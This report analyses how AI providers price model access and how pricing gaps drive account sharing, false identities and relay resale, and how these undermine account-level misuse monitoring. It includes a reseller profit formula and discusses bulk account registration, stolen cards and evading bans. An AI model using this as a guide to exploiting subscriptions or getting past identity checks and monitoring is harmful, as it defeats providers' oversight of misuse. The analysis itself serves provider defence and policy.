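# How AI Pricing Affects Misuse, Resale and the Monitoring of Users

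## How access to AI models is sold and how misuse is monitored

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run large language models on their own computers and sell access to the models. Customers use a website or app, or write software that sends requests over the internet, and the company returns the model's output. The same model usually has several prices. One customer pays a monthly fee, another pays by the amount of text, a newcomer pays nothing, and a start-up spends free credit. These differences affect safety as well as revenue, because someone who gets usage cheaply through one channel can pass it on to people who would pay more through another. The provider then no longer knows who is using its model, and much of its defence against misuse depends on that knowledge.

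### Tokens and the API

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces a few characters long. A short common word is often a single token, a long one several. Providers meter tokens because the computing work grows with the number that a model processes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the formula behind its bills to large business customers:

charge = (input tokens × input rate + cached input tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

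Input is everything the customer sends, including documents and the earlier part of a conversation. Cached input, which the provider has recently processed and stored for reuse, costs far less than other input. Output, which is what the model writes, costs the most.

Software sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface). Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can make requests at the account holder's expense.

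### Four ways of charging

Under per-token billing, the customer pays a published rate, called the list price, for every token. In November 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with cached text at $0.20. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the same input and output prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and a quarter of those prices for GPT-6.2 Sol.

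Suppose a coding session on Fable 5.2 sends 200,000 tokens of new text, rereads 2 million tokens from the cache and writes 50,000. Leaving aside any fee for storing text in the cache, that costs $1.60 plus $0.40 plus $2.00, or $4.00. Without the cache, the same session would cost $19.60. So a claim that someone got a certain dollar value of tokens from an account is hard to judge without knowing how much of the text came from the cache. Prices also depend on speed. Anthropic doubles its rates for a faster mode, while OpenAI takes 30% or 40% off some background requests that can wait two or eight hours.

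A flat-rate subscription charges a fixed monthly fee for use up to stated limits. Anthropic charges $20 a month in the United States for Claude Pro. The plan has one usage limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, and it does not include the API. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists a plan with five times as much usage for $100. OpenAI charges $8 for its entry plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Go*), $20 for its middle plan (*What is ChatGPT Plus*), and $100, $200 or $500 for ChatGPT Pro, depending on the tier (*About ChatGPT Pro tiers*).

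A buyer cannot tell from any of this how many tokens the fee covers. Anthropic states the limits of its larger plans as multiples of Pro, and says that how quickly a user reaches them depends on the model, the length of the chats and the size of the files. Outsiders therefore have to measure for themselves the price gap, meaning the difference between what an account costs its holder and what its usage would cost at list price.

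A free tier gives users a smaller allowance at no charge, and the allowance usually renews. Anyone in a supported country can open a free Claude account with an email address, but the account doesn't include Anthropic's stronger models, Opus and Fable. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon's cloud division, gives free users 50 credits a month. A free trial is similar but ends after a set time or amount of use. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines open-source software that turns free access into unofficial APIs. Of the 64 services this software drew on, 51 had a free tier, 24 had a trial and 18 had some form of promotional credit.

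Promotional credit is an amount of free usage that a provider gives to new customers, start-ups or students. Google Cloud, for example, gives new customers $300 in credit. According to its *Free cloud features and trial offer*, the trial ends when the customer has spent the credit or after 90 days. The credit's value for AI is limited because customers cannot spend it on the Gemini API in AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, or on other companies' models that Google Cloud offers as managed APIs.

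Real plans mix these methods. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, subscribers who hit a limit can continue at pay-as-you-go prices. The $100 Max plan also includes $100 of API credit a month, so a subscriber who claims it gets API usage worth the full fee at list prices, on top of the subscription's own usage. GitHub (2026) went furthest towards metering with Copilot, its coding assistant. Since June 2026 the $10 plan has included $10 of credit, which token use draws down at published API rates. Although still called a subscription, the plan works like prepaid per-token billing, apart from some unmetered features such as code completion.

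### Why one product has several prices

Providers offer free tiers and credits to attract users. People who would never enter a card number to try a chatbot will use a free one, and a start-up that builds its product on free credit may become a paying customer once the credit runs out.

Subscriptions make bills predictable. Users have little idea how many tokens an answer will take, and the number is much harder to guess when they use an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps on its own). A fixed fee also lets light users subsidize heavy ones, as gym memberships do.

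In a hypothetical plan, 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them each use $10 worth of tokens at list price, and the other five each use $150 worth. The provider collects $2,000 and delivers usage with a list price of $1,700. If ten of the light users become heavy users, revenue stays at $2,000 but usage rises to $3,100. The plan may still make money, since list price is presumably well above what the tokens cost the provider to produce, but its margin depends on heavy users remaining a small minority.

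Agents put flat-rate pricing under strain. GitHub said it changed Copilot because a quick question and an autonomous coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub had been absorbing much of the difference. Anthropic had responded to the same problem a year earlier, in July 2025, by announcing weekly limits that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025) reported that one person had run up tens of thousands of dollars of model usage on a single $200 subscription, and that Anthropic also blamed customers who shared and resold accounts. The $200 case is an anecdote, and usage worth a hundred or more times the subscription price can't be typical, but the arithmetic above shows that a plan can support only a few such accounts.

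Promotions can also reopen a gap between what customers pay and how much usage they get, just after a provider has closed it. When GitHub moved its business customers to credits equal to their fees, it eased the change by giving $19 seats $30 of credit a month, and $39 seats $70, from June to August.

### Two layers of monitoring

Providers look for misuse in two ways, which need very different information.

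A misuse classifier is a program, often a small model itself, that scores a single request or reply for signs of a forbidden use and triggers a response. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic sends many flagged queries to less capable models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Customers on the API have to set up this fallback themselves. A classifier generally works equally well whoever is asking, but Anthropic adjusts these safeguards for security teams and life scientists who pass its verification programmes.

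Judging requests one at a time can miss misuse, because a lot of it consists of ordinary requests. A single question about how some brand of office router handles passwords is unremarkable, but forty in a week, each about equipment at a different hospital, are suspicious. Only someone who sees the questions together will notice the pattern. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is hard to spot for the same reason, since each prompt may look like homework.

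In account-level monitoring, a provider judges an account by its history: how much it sends, when and from where, and how often the classifiers have flagged it. This requires keeping records, and Anthropic by default retains data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. For business customers who do not want their prompts on a provider's servers, Anthropic is preparing a version that runs the automated checks on data in the customer's own systems.

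In a thread on the user forum of Cursor, a coding tool, titled *Just confused on usage in this new plan*, someone who appeared to be on Cursor's staff told a customer that their account had averaged one request about every 90 seconds, day and night, since a new plan began. That is about 960 requests a day. Even if no single request looked unusual, the staff member took the pattern as a sign of automation or of several people sharing the account, both of which violate Cursor's terms. The customer replied that every login came from home or the office and that they had bought the top plan because they were a heavy user. The request rate is consistent with either explanation, which shows that usage history is better at raising suspicion than at establishing who used an account.

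A bad history leads to a warning, a tighter limit, a suspension or a ban, which the user can sometimes appeal. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may also train on material it has flagged for safety review to get better at detecting harmful content, even when the user has opted out of training.

### What an account has to stand for

Account-level monitoring relies on the assumption that each account represents one answerable person or organisation. If the forty router questions come from forty accounts, no single account shows a pattern. When four hundred strangers send their questions through one account, it shows too many patterns, and a ban would cut off all of them.

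Providers' contracts make someone responsible for each account. Anthropic's consumer terms require correct and complete account information and make the holder responsible for all activity under the account. OpenAI's *Business Terms* do the same for companies and also make the company responsible for its own end users. One account can therefore cover ten thousand employees, as long as someone is responsible for them. The holder of a free account with a throwaway email address is just as responsible under the contract as a bank with a signed agreement, but the provider may have no idea who that holder is.

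From here on, accountability means that the provider can attribute use, act on it and make the action last. Attribution is linking a request to the person or organisation that made it. Acting means warning, restricting or removing that person or organisation without affecting many others. An action lasts if its target can't easily come back, which depends on the identity cost, the cost of opening one more account that passes the provider's checks.

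Whether a ban lasts and whether it affects only the person responsible depend partly on how access is sold. A provider can instantly close a free account that requires only an email address, but its owner can open another within minutes. A ban on a family's shared subscription might well last, but it punishes five people for what one did. Bans work better on every count when a company gives each employee a separate login. The company can identify the employee and remove them, and if it refuses, the provider can cut off the company, which would find it hard to return as a different company.

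### Sharing, false identities and resale

Discussions of account abuse tend to run together three behaviours that damage accountability in different places.

Several people may share a login to one account, usually with the knowledge of an account holder who gave true details. The provider knows who the customer is but can't tell which person made a request. Customers can also share an allowance without sharing a login. GitHub, for example, lets a business pool its Copilot credits across all its staff, with budgets down to the individual user, and requests can still be traced to the person who made them.

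Some people open accounts under false identities, using a name, card or school that is invented, borrowed or bought, typically to claim a free allowance again or return after a ban. Each account may have only one user and a normal history. Discounts for particular groups give people another reason to lie, so OpenAI's *Education Terms* allow it to ask teachers for a school email domain or send them to an outside identity-verification company. Opening a second account under one's own name may break the rules of an offer, but it is less serious because the provider still knows who the user is.

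Reselling access means charging other people to use an account. The seller may share the account's login, but a relay, an unauthorised service that forwards customers' requests through accounts it controls, doesn't need to. Hou and colleagues describe how the operator of a relay can keep the provider's credentials and issue its own keys to customers, so that many people's use appears under one identity. This can happen even when everything the operator told the provider at sign-up is true.

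Resale is also the hardest of the three to define, because much of the AI industry consists of companies that buy model access and sell something made with it. OpenAI expressly allows business customers to build its API into their own applications and offer those to end users, but its business terms forbid them to resell or lease access to their accounts. An accounting program with a built-in assistant is clearly allowed under these rules, while a website that sells bare model access at a discount is clearly not. It is less clear whether the rules allow a chat app that adds little beyond its own branding.

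Typical terms forbid all three, though not equally clearly. Anthropic's consumer terms ban sharing login details, making an account available to anyone else, and reselling the service. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* bar customers from selling, trading or giving away credit. Hou and colleagues read the terms of 62 services and found that 50 restricted redistribution, 48 restricted account sharing, and 35 restricted multiple accounts or repeated claims of free allowances. These counts include partial bans, such as a clause that covers only commercial resale. The sample may not represent the whole industry, because it consists of services whose free access somebody had already repackaged. The figure of 35 probably understates how many providers forbid false identities. A provider with no rule against second accounts may still require accurate account information, as Anthropic and OpenAI do,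 and that rule prohibits even a single account under an invented identity.

These behaviours often occur together. Hou and colleagues cite a case from the security company Stytch in which attackers created thousands of accounts at Kilo Code, a coding service, to collect free credits. The attackers then sold some of the accounts and routed paying customers' requests through others.

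## Calculating what a price gap is worth to a reseller

### Why two prices need a barrier to resale

A company that sells the same thing at two prices has to stop customers who pay the lower price from reselling it to those who would pay the higher one. A cinema can charge children less because a child's ticket won't admit an adult. *Price Discrimination* (Varian, 1987), a survey of the economic theory, lists preventing resale as one of three conditions for such pricing to work. The seller also needs some market power, which lets it charge more than an extra unit costs to produce, and a way to sort customers into groups.

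AI providers sort customers fairly well. Migdal (2026), in *Claude Code pricing*, calls Anthropic's subscriptions a subsidy that also segments the market. Developers get used to the product on cheap seats, and a company that outgrows 150 seats has to move to a plan that bills every token at list price. For every company Migdal had talked to that made this move, the bill at least doubled.

Preventing resale is much harder. Varian lists four common barriers, and none of them holds up well for access to a model.

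Some services, such as haircuts, are hard to resell by their nature. Access to a model is also a service, but the customer receives text, and the model works the same way whoever is asking. A reseller only needs to forward a buyer's request and return the reply. Transport costs and tariffs, which let publishers charge different prices for a book in different countries, don't apply to data sent over the internet.

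A company can also forbid resale by contract, as most AI providers do. But a contract deters only people the provider can identify, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a substantial market in unofficial API services that exists despite such terms.

The remaining way to make resale harder is to change the product, as software firms do when they sell students an edition with fewer features. AI providers do something similar when they leave the API out of a subscription. Automated access would let customers use the cheaper subscription in place of the API, and 57 of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues read restrict it. But a reseller can get automated access anyway with open-source software of the kind Hou and colleagues examined.

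### The profit on one account

Suppose that a seller pays for one month of a subscription and sells the usage to other people. The profit on that account is

profit = s·u·d·V − p − c

where

- V is what the account's full usage for the month would cost at list price
- d is the resale price as a share of list price
- u is the share of the usage that the seller manages to sell
- s is the share of the month that passes before the provider bans the account
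- p is the fee
- c is the identity cost of opening the account

This example assumes a fee of $200, usage worth $3,000 at list price, and enough customers to sell all of it (u = 1). It leaves out the identity cost for now. At d = 10%, the seller takes in $10 a day, so an account has to last 20 days to recover the fee. An account that lasts the full month brings in $300, for a profit of $100. At d = 30%, the same account brings in $900, for a profit of $700, and breaks even in under seven days.

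Both discounts are realistic. Qian (2026) found that relays serving Chinese developers usually charge 70% to 90% below list price.

An account breaks even after 30 × (p + c) ÷ (u·d·V) days. An identity cost of $30 delays break-even by three days at the lower resale price and by one day at the higher.

The assumed V is close to what one working developer got from a $200 plan. Migdal recorded usage with a list price of $2,986 on Anthropic's $200 plan in July 2026, and $2,092 on the $100 plan the month before. A reseller can get more from a plan, since customers in several time zones will use up an allowance that one person would leave partly unused. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding tasks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's $200 plans until it hit the weekly limits. TechSpot reported that the firm estimated the maximum monthly usage to be worth about $8,000 on Anthropic's plan and up to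 $14,000 on OpenAI's.

A forum post that Migdal found supports the estimate for Anthropic. A user reported usage worth $1,850 a month at half the limits of the $100 plan, or $3,700 at the full limits. The $200 plan has twice the weekly allowance, so its full use would be worth about $7,400 a month. With V at $8,000, a reseller recovers the $200 fee in seven and a half days by selling at 10% of list price, and in two and a half days at 30%. The worked example is therefore cautious, at least for a seller with plenty of customers.

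Fully used accounts are also expensive for the provider. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic breaks even on its $20 and $100 plans when customers use about 20% of their allowance, while OpenAI starts to lose money on the equivalent plans above 11.4%. If the cost of serving an account rises in proportion to use, a fully used $100 account costs Anthropic about $500 a month, so the company loses about $400 a month on each one that a reseller uses fully.

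### Credits, metered plans and stolen cards

The same formula applies to the other ways of charging. The table assumes the seller uses everything up before a ban, and it leaves out identity cost.

| What the seller resells | Cost to the seller | Usage at list price | Profit at 10% of list | Profit at 30% of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-rate subscription | $200 | $3,000 | $100 | $700 |
| Plan that includes usage equal to its fee | $10 | $10 | −$9 | −$7 |
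| Tokens bought at list price | $1,000 | $1,000 | −$900 | −$700 |
| Small sign-up credit | $0 | $5 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Cloud sign-up credit | $0 | $100 | $10 | $30 |
| Start-up credit | $0 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |

A reseller who charges less than list price loses money on a plan like Copilot's, which provides $10 of usage for $10, and on tokens bought legitimately at list price. To profit from selling at 10% of list price, a reseller needs an account that provides usage worth more than ten times its fee.

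Included API credit adds to what a reseller can earn when it comes on top of a large flat-rate allowance. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, the $200 plan now includes $200 of API credit a month. Subscribers can claim it after seven days, so a reseller whose account is banned in the first week gets none of it. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI followed with the same benefit on its $100, $200 and $500 plans. Selling the $200 credit at 10% of list price earns a reseller $20, which brings the break-even point in the example forward from day 20 to day 18.

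Resellers pay no fee for free credit, so their only cost is obtaining an identity for each account. Qian reports that some relays register accounts in bulk to collect a $5 credit from Anthropic. When that credit sells for 50 cents, an identity check that costs the seller $1 to pass would make the trade unprofitable. Okta, a company that makes login and identity software, found a relay that attributed its low prices to the $100 credit that Amazon's cloud division gives new accounts. The relay charged 5% to 15% of list price, so each credit brought in $5 to $15. Amazon offered a second $100 to users who completed certain tasks, which would double the revenue but add some work.

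Start-up credits are far larger. According to Okta, Anthropic's are worth $25,000 to $100,000 and Google's up to $350,000. Start-ups have to apply for Anthropic's credits, and inventing a plausible company takes much more effort than inventing an email address. But an application is worth the effort for a seller who expects to make $2,500 or more from one approval.

When a seller is spending a credit, how fast they can use it matters more than how long the account lasts. One of Migdal's coding sessions used $181 worth of tokens in 24 hours. At that rate, one customer would use up a $100 credit in about 13 hours, before the provider had much account history to judge.

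When a seller uses a stolen card, p is zero whatever the provider charges, because somebody else pays. The seller therefore makes a profit even if the provider bills per token at full price.

### What a provider can change

Providers control V and p directly, and they influence c and s through identity checks and enforcement. The next table starts from the $200 subscription and shows how far each quantity would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reduce the reseller's profit to zero.

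| Quantity | Starting value | Break-even at 10% of list | Break-even at 30% of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, usage at list price | $3,000 | $2,000 | $667 |
| p, monthly fee | $200 | $300 | $900 |
| c, identity cost | $0 | $100 | $700 |
| s, survival | 30 days | 20 days | 6.7 days |

Modest changes to the fee or the allowance are enough to stop a reseller who charges 10%. To stop one who charges 30%, a provider that relied on price alone would have to more than quadruple the fee or cut the allowance by more than three-quarters.

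A smaller allowance might affect fewer honest customers than expected. Anthropic puts the average cost of its coding tool across business deployments at $150 to $250 per developer a month. Even an allowance of $667 is well above that. But the average comes from companies that may pay for every token and watch their bills, whereas people buy a $200 subscription because they expect to use a lot. Migdal would have hit a $2,000 limit in July.

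Providers can also reduce V by lowering the list price, which takes nothing away from subscribers. Of the $181 in Migdal's 24-hour session, $86 was for rereading cached text at $1 per million tokens. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which charges $0.20 for this. At that rate, the rereading would have cost $17 and the session about $112, even if no other price changed. If the rest of July's usage had the same mix, the $2,986 would fall to about $1,850. Reselling that usage at 10% of the new list price would bring in $185, less than the fee. This assumes that Anthropic didn't enlarge the allowance when it cut the price, but a measured price gap can still go out of date within months.

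The resale price depends on the market, but a provider can push it up. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest price at which a seller can stay in business:

lowest d = (p + c) ÷ (s·u·V)

In the example, this is 6.7% of list price for an account that lasts the whole month. It rises to 13.3% if accounts last 15 days, and to 20% if each also costs $100 to open. So enforcement that fails to end resale may still make resold access more expensive, which gives buyers who came for the discount less reason to put up with an unreliable seller.

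An account's survival time matters less if the account can use its allowance quickly. The formula assumes sales are spread evenly over the month, but a seller who fears a ban would rather sell as much as possible on the first day. A week's share of $3,000 is $700, which sells for $210 at 30% of list price. A reseller who could use the whole weekly allowance at once would therefore recover the $200 fee almost immediately.

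Anthropic's five-hour limit used to prevent this on every plan. In October 2026, Anthropic dropped the limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, now called Ultra. Newer accounts keep the limit until Anthropic verifies them, which EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) describes as a measure against fraud and abuse. Verification is automatic and uses account and payment history, according to *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The accounts most likely to be throwaways therefore have to use their allowance slowly, which gives Anthropic time to ban them before they earn back the subscription price.

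### One seller posing as many customers

The formula describes one account, but a seller can open more. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one actor presents many identities to a system that treats each as a separate participant. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers do jobs for one another with nobody in charge. Such networks guard against faulty members by giving the same job to several of them, which fails if those members are secretly the same actor. Douceur showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as every participant having similar resources.

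An AI provider is a central authority, since it decides who gets an account. But its decisions are only as reliable as its checks, and people sell most of the things that providers check. Qian cites the black market for scans from Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to check that each user was a different person. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. A provider can therefore make an extra identity expensive but not impossible to get, and c measures how expensive it is.

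A rule of "one per customer" is in practice a rule of one per identity. A weekly limit caps what each account can supply, but a seller with ten accounts has ten weekly limits. If one account earns $100 a month, a hundred earn $10,000, provided the seller can find enough customers and identities. Anthropic has reported a single network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

Identity cost takes a larger share of the profit on small accounts. Anthropic's $20 plan has a tenth of the $200 plan's weekly allowance at a tenth of the price. If V is also a tenth, at $300, a reseller who charges 10% of list price earns $10 a month from the small plan, and an identity cost of $10 wipes that out. An identity cost of $100 would be needed to wipe out the profit on the large plan. Ten small accounts give a seller the same usage as one large account for the same fees, but they require ten identities.

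The formula counts the whole cost of an identity in a single month, which overstates the monthly cost if the account lasts longer. A seller who pays $30 for an identity and keeps the account for six months pays $5 a month. The seller might also use the same identity to open accounts with several providers, unless the providers share information about identities.

### Where the formula falls short

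The formula uses the average time an account survives, so it doesn't account for the risk that a provider may find links between accounts and ban a whole pool at once. Suppose a seller pays $20,000 a month for 100 subscriptions, each of which brings in $10 a day. If the accounts fail independently and last 24 days on average, the pool takes in about $24,000 a month, for a profit of $4,000. If instead the whole pool survives four months out of five and is banned on the first day of the fifth, average survival is still 24 days and average profit is still $4,000 a month. But in the bad month the seller loses the full $20,000 and can't supply usage that customers have already paid for. A small operator might not recover from that, so banning whole pools deters sellers more than the formula implies.

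Bans may deter the trade as a whole less than they deter any one seller. Qian describes a supply chain in which different people sell accounts, run relays and find customers. After a ban, the account merchants and customers remain, and a new relay can start within hours.

The calculation is different for subscribers who sell what they don't use. A developer might buy the $200 plan for personal use, need $250 worth of tokens a month, and sell the remaining $2,750 worth at 10% of list price. The sales would bring in $275, more than the fee. Because the developer would have paid the fee anyway, p is effectively zero, so there is no break-even time and every sale is profit. The only deterrent is the risk of losing an account the developer relies on. There may be a lot of unused allowance to sell. According to Bassam Tabbara of the software company Upbound, the average engineer at Uber used between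 $150 and $250 of Claude Code a month, while power users used $500 to $2,000.

A relay may also earn money from more than resale. Some operators reportedly keep customers' prompts and the model's answers and sell them as training data. Qian could not verify how common this is, but several Chinese developers said the data was the real source of profit. A relay with this income can charge less than the lowest price the formula allows. The formula also leaves out running costs such as software, payment fees and customer support, which raise the lowest price a relay can charge.

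The most serious limitation is that some buyers aren't looking for a discount. *Real Money, Fake Models* traces demand for unofficial services partly to regional restrictions, and a developer in a country that a provider doesn't serve can't buy at list price. Okta adds anonymity as another motive. Relays can hide a customer's network address, and many accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details. Someone the provider has banned has reason to want both access and anonymity, so price changes may have the least effect on the people who most worry a safety team.

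For such buyers, d can be more than 100%. A seller who buys $1,000 worth of tokens honestly and resells them at 120% of list price makes $200 before identity cost, even with no price gap. Changing V or p can't remove that profit, so the provider has to rely on identity checks and bans.

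## Limiting sharing and resale of flat-rate subscriptions

Price changes have little effect on buyers who will pay extra to stay anonymous, but they affect how much cheap usage is available to share or resell. Among paying customers, those with large flat-rate subscriptions have the most of this usage. Since 2025, providers have tried several ways to limit what these subscriptions can supply. Some make sharing less attractive, while others only reduce the cost of sharing to the provider.

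### Why a flat fee depends on modest use

A flat fee works when most customers use a service modestly and their needs vary independently. The provider can't predict what one subscriber will do in a month, but the differences average out across thousands of subscribers. Suppose 10,000 people use an average of $10 worth of tokens a month at list price, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they differ) of $30. If they act independently, the group's average has a standard deviation of $30 ÷ √10,000, or 30 cents. A provider that charges $20 can be almost certain that average usage will stay close to $10.

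Customers benefit from averaging too. In *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods*, Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1997) analyse subscription pricing as a way to combine a customer's demand across periods. A student who relies on a chatbot in exam week and doesn't use it over the holidays pays the same every month, and never has to decide whether one more question is worth the money.

Agents break this arrangement by raising average usage. If 500 of the 10,000 subscribers leave agents running and use $1,000 worth of tokens each, while the rest use $10, the average rises to $59.50. Signing up more customers with the same mix of usage doesn't lower it. People also have natural limits that software lacks. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), a person sends at most hundreds of prompts a day, while an agent that writes code on its own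 sends thousands of requests.

OpenAI's own researchers give a sense of how much keen users consume when neither price nor a usage limit holds them back. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day in computing costs on agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. The company may not have measured both figures in the same way, so the apparent fourfold rise is uncertain. But $2,400 a day comes to about $50,000 over 21 working days, or 250 times the price of a $200 subscription. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI's $200 plan could supply at most $14,000 worth of use in a month, which a researcher would use up in under six days at that rate. These researchers aren't typical subscribers, because they don't pay their own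 bills and they work for the company that makes the models.

Agents also make it harder to tell heavy use from sharing. The Cursor customer whose account averaged a request every 90 seconds, day and night, denied sharing it. Such denials become more believable as more people use agents.

### When a seller gains from sharing

Sharing isn't always bad for a seller. Economists worked out when it helps by studying books, videotapes and software. Varian (2000), in *Buying, Sharing and Renting Information Goods*, considers a club of k people who buy one copy of a book between them. Printing a copy costs the publisher m, and sharing costs each member h in waiting and inconvenience. One reading therefore costs m if everyone buys a copy, and m ÷ k + h if the club shares. The publisher makes more money from clubs when sharing is the cheaper way to produce a reading, which is when

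h < m × (k − 1) ÷ k

If a book costs $10 to print and five people share it, each bearing $1 of inconvenience, a reading costs $3 ($2 for printing plus the $1) instead of $10. The five will together pay more for the copy than one reader would, and the publisher prints one book instead of five, so both the publisher and the readers gain. If printing and sharing both cost nothing, the publisher multiplies its price by the number of readers, and nobody is better or worse off.

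Sharing a printed book saves the cost of producing more copies, but sharing a language model account saves no computing. Five people who each ask a model to fix a program need five separate runs. If m is the computing cost of a run and h is the inconvenience of sharing, valued in money, each use costs m without sharing and m + h with it. Sharing is cheaper only if h is negative, meaning that people find a shared account more convenient than their own. The provider does save the cost of administering a few extra accounts, but that is presumably small next to the computing cost.

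Bakos, Brynjolfsson and Lichtman (1998), in *Shared Information Goods*, found another way in which sharing can raise profit, even when it saves nothing on production. Groups differ less than individuals in what they will pay, so it is easier to find one price that suits nearly all of them. In their example, six people would pay at most $5, $7, $9, $11, $13 and $15 for a product that costs nothing to copy. A seller who has to set one price does best at $9, which four people will pay, for revenue of $36. Now suppose the six share in pairs, $5 with $15, $7 with $13, and $9 with $11. If each pair will pay what its members would have paid separately, every pair will pay $20, and the seller collects $60. Even the worst pairing for the seller brings in $40.

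Computing costs weaken this effect but don't always remove it. If each person's use costs the seller $4, the best price without sharing is $11, for a profit of $21, while the ideal pairs still yield a profit of $36. If each person's use costs $9, the best profit without sharing is $8, while the pairs yield only $6. At that cost, the seller is better off without the $5 and $7 buyers, but the pairs include them.

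For AI subscriptions, the conditions this gain depends on are a bigger problem than the computing cost. The seller has to raise its price to what a pair will pay, which drives away people who don't share. Bakos and colleagues calculated the seller's profit when some customers buy alone and others in pairs. If everyone buys in pairs, profit is about 9% higher than without sharing. If only a quarter of the buying groups are pairs, profit is about 3% lower, and sharing raises profit only when pairs make up more than about 59% of the groups. In one of their simulations, groups of exactly three raised profit by 15%, but a mixture of many small groups and a few large ones cut it by 25%. One AI subscription might serve a single developer, a family of four or a relay's several hundred customers, so no one fee suits them all.

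The model also assumes that a group will pay the sum of what its members would each pay. Bakos and colleagues think this is realistic only for small groups such as friends and families, because people in larger groups try to let others pay. A relay's customers pay the relay, and the provider receives one ordinary fee however many customers the relay has.

Sharing can be expensive for the provider even within a family. SemiAnalysis's break-even estimate implies that each 10% of the allowance on a $100 plan costs Anthropic about $50. Four people who each use 10% therefore cost about $200 to serve. They pay $400 in total if they have separate plans, but only $100 if they share one. Even if three of them would never have paid for their own plans, sharing turns a $50 profit on one user into a $100 loss on four.

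Varian finds that sellers also gain when a sharing market separates customers who will pay a lot from those who won't. Video shops did this for film studios, since enthusiasts bought tapes and everyone else rented. A relay can likewise reach people who would never pay list price. But a rental cost the studio nothing, whereas every request through a relay uses the provider's computing power.

Software companies found a way to charge for sharing. Varian recounts that in the 1980s groups of people commonly bought one copy of a program and shared it illegally, and that producers later encouraged sharing by selling site licences. Group plans and pooled credits are the AI equivalent. They let a provider charge for several people's use while each person keeps a separate login.

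### Anthropic's weekly limits

In July 2025, Anthropic emailed its subscribers to announce weekly limits on top of the existing limit that reset every five hours. The Hacker News user thebestmoshe posted the email's text in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*. Anthropic said it had found account sharing and resale, and customers running its coding agent, Claude Code, around the clock. It said all of these were straining its capacity. In posts quoted by Willison (2025), the company described continuous use as remarkable and worth supporting, but said "a few outlying cases are very costly". It gave the example of a customer who used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan.

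The five-hour limit alone had favoured accounts that were in use day and night. A week contains about 33 five-hour periods. Someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, uses about ten of them, so an account that people in several time zones share could get about three times as much use. A weekly limit removes most of that advantage, because the total no longer depends on how many hours the account is active.

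The new limits still left plenty of room to share Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time, but very little to share the stronger Opus 4. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic told subscribers to the $200 plan to expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet and 24 to 40 hours with Opus. A week has only 168 hours, so a subscriber could use the full Sonnet allowance only by running sessions at the same time. It was enough for 6 to 12 people to each run one session for 40 hours, while the Opus allowance covered at most one person's working week.

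Anthropic expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, but didn't say how many of them were sharing or reselling. One person in the Hacker News thread used Claude Code with Opus for about five hours a day, four days a week, running a single session at a time and never overnight. A usage tracker estimated that this use would have cost about $1,800 at API prices for the month so far, nine times the $200 fee for the person's plan. If the tracker was right, one person's ordinary work could reach that level before the month ended. Another commenter found it hard to believe that 5% of customers were sharing accounts or running Claude overnight. Much of the affected group may have been heavy users who weren't sharing or reselling.

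Others in the thread complained that they couldn't see how much of their allowance remained. One OpenAI customer said that a weekly limit without a meter led them to use far less than they had paid for. Flat fees are profitable because customers leave some of their allowance unused, so hidden limits benefit the provider. Anthropic now shows subscribers their use in their account settings. This lets honest customers plan their work, but it also shows anyone tempted to sell spare allowance how much they have.

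Anthropic has since loosened the limits. In summer 2026 it temporarily raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%, and in September it replaced this with a permanent increase of 25% over the old standard. Reece (2026) pointed out that this was a 17% cut for customers used to the summer allowance. But each subscription can still supply 25% more usage than before the summer for the same fee, which raises both its value to honest customers and the possible profit from reselling it.

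### The dispute over third-party agent tools

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering third-party agent tools under its flat-rate subscriptions, starting with OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model lasting memory, access to tools and a connection to messaging apps. People often leave OpenClaw running all day. Subscribers could still use Claude through it, but they had to pay for each token, either through the API or as extra usage on top of their plan. Some said their costs rose by a factor of 10 to 50, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

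Anthropic attributed the decision to limited capacity. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that the company hadn't designed its subscriptions for this kind of use. The company also said that such tools made poor use of cached text. In the earlier example of a coding session on Fable 5.2, the same work costs $4.00 with the cache and $19.60 without it. A cache helps only when a new request begins with the same text as the last one, so a tool that keeps rearranging its instructions can lose most of the saving.

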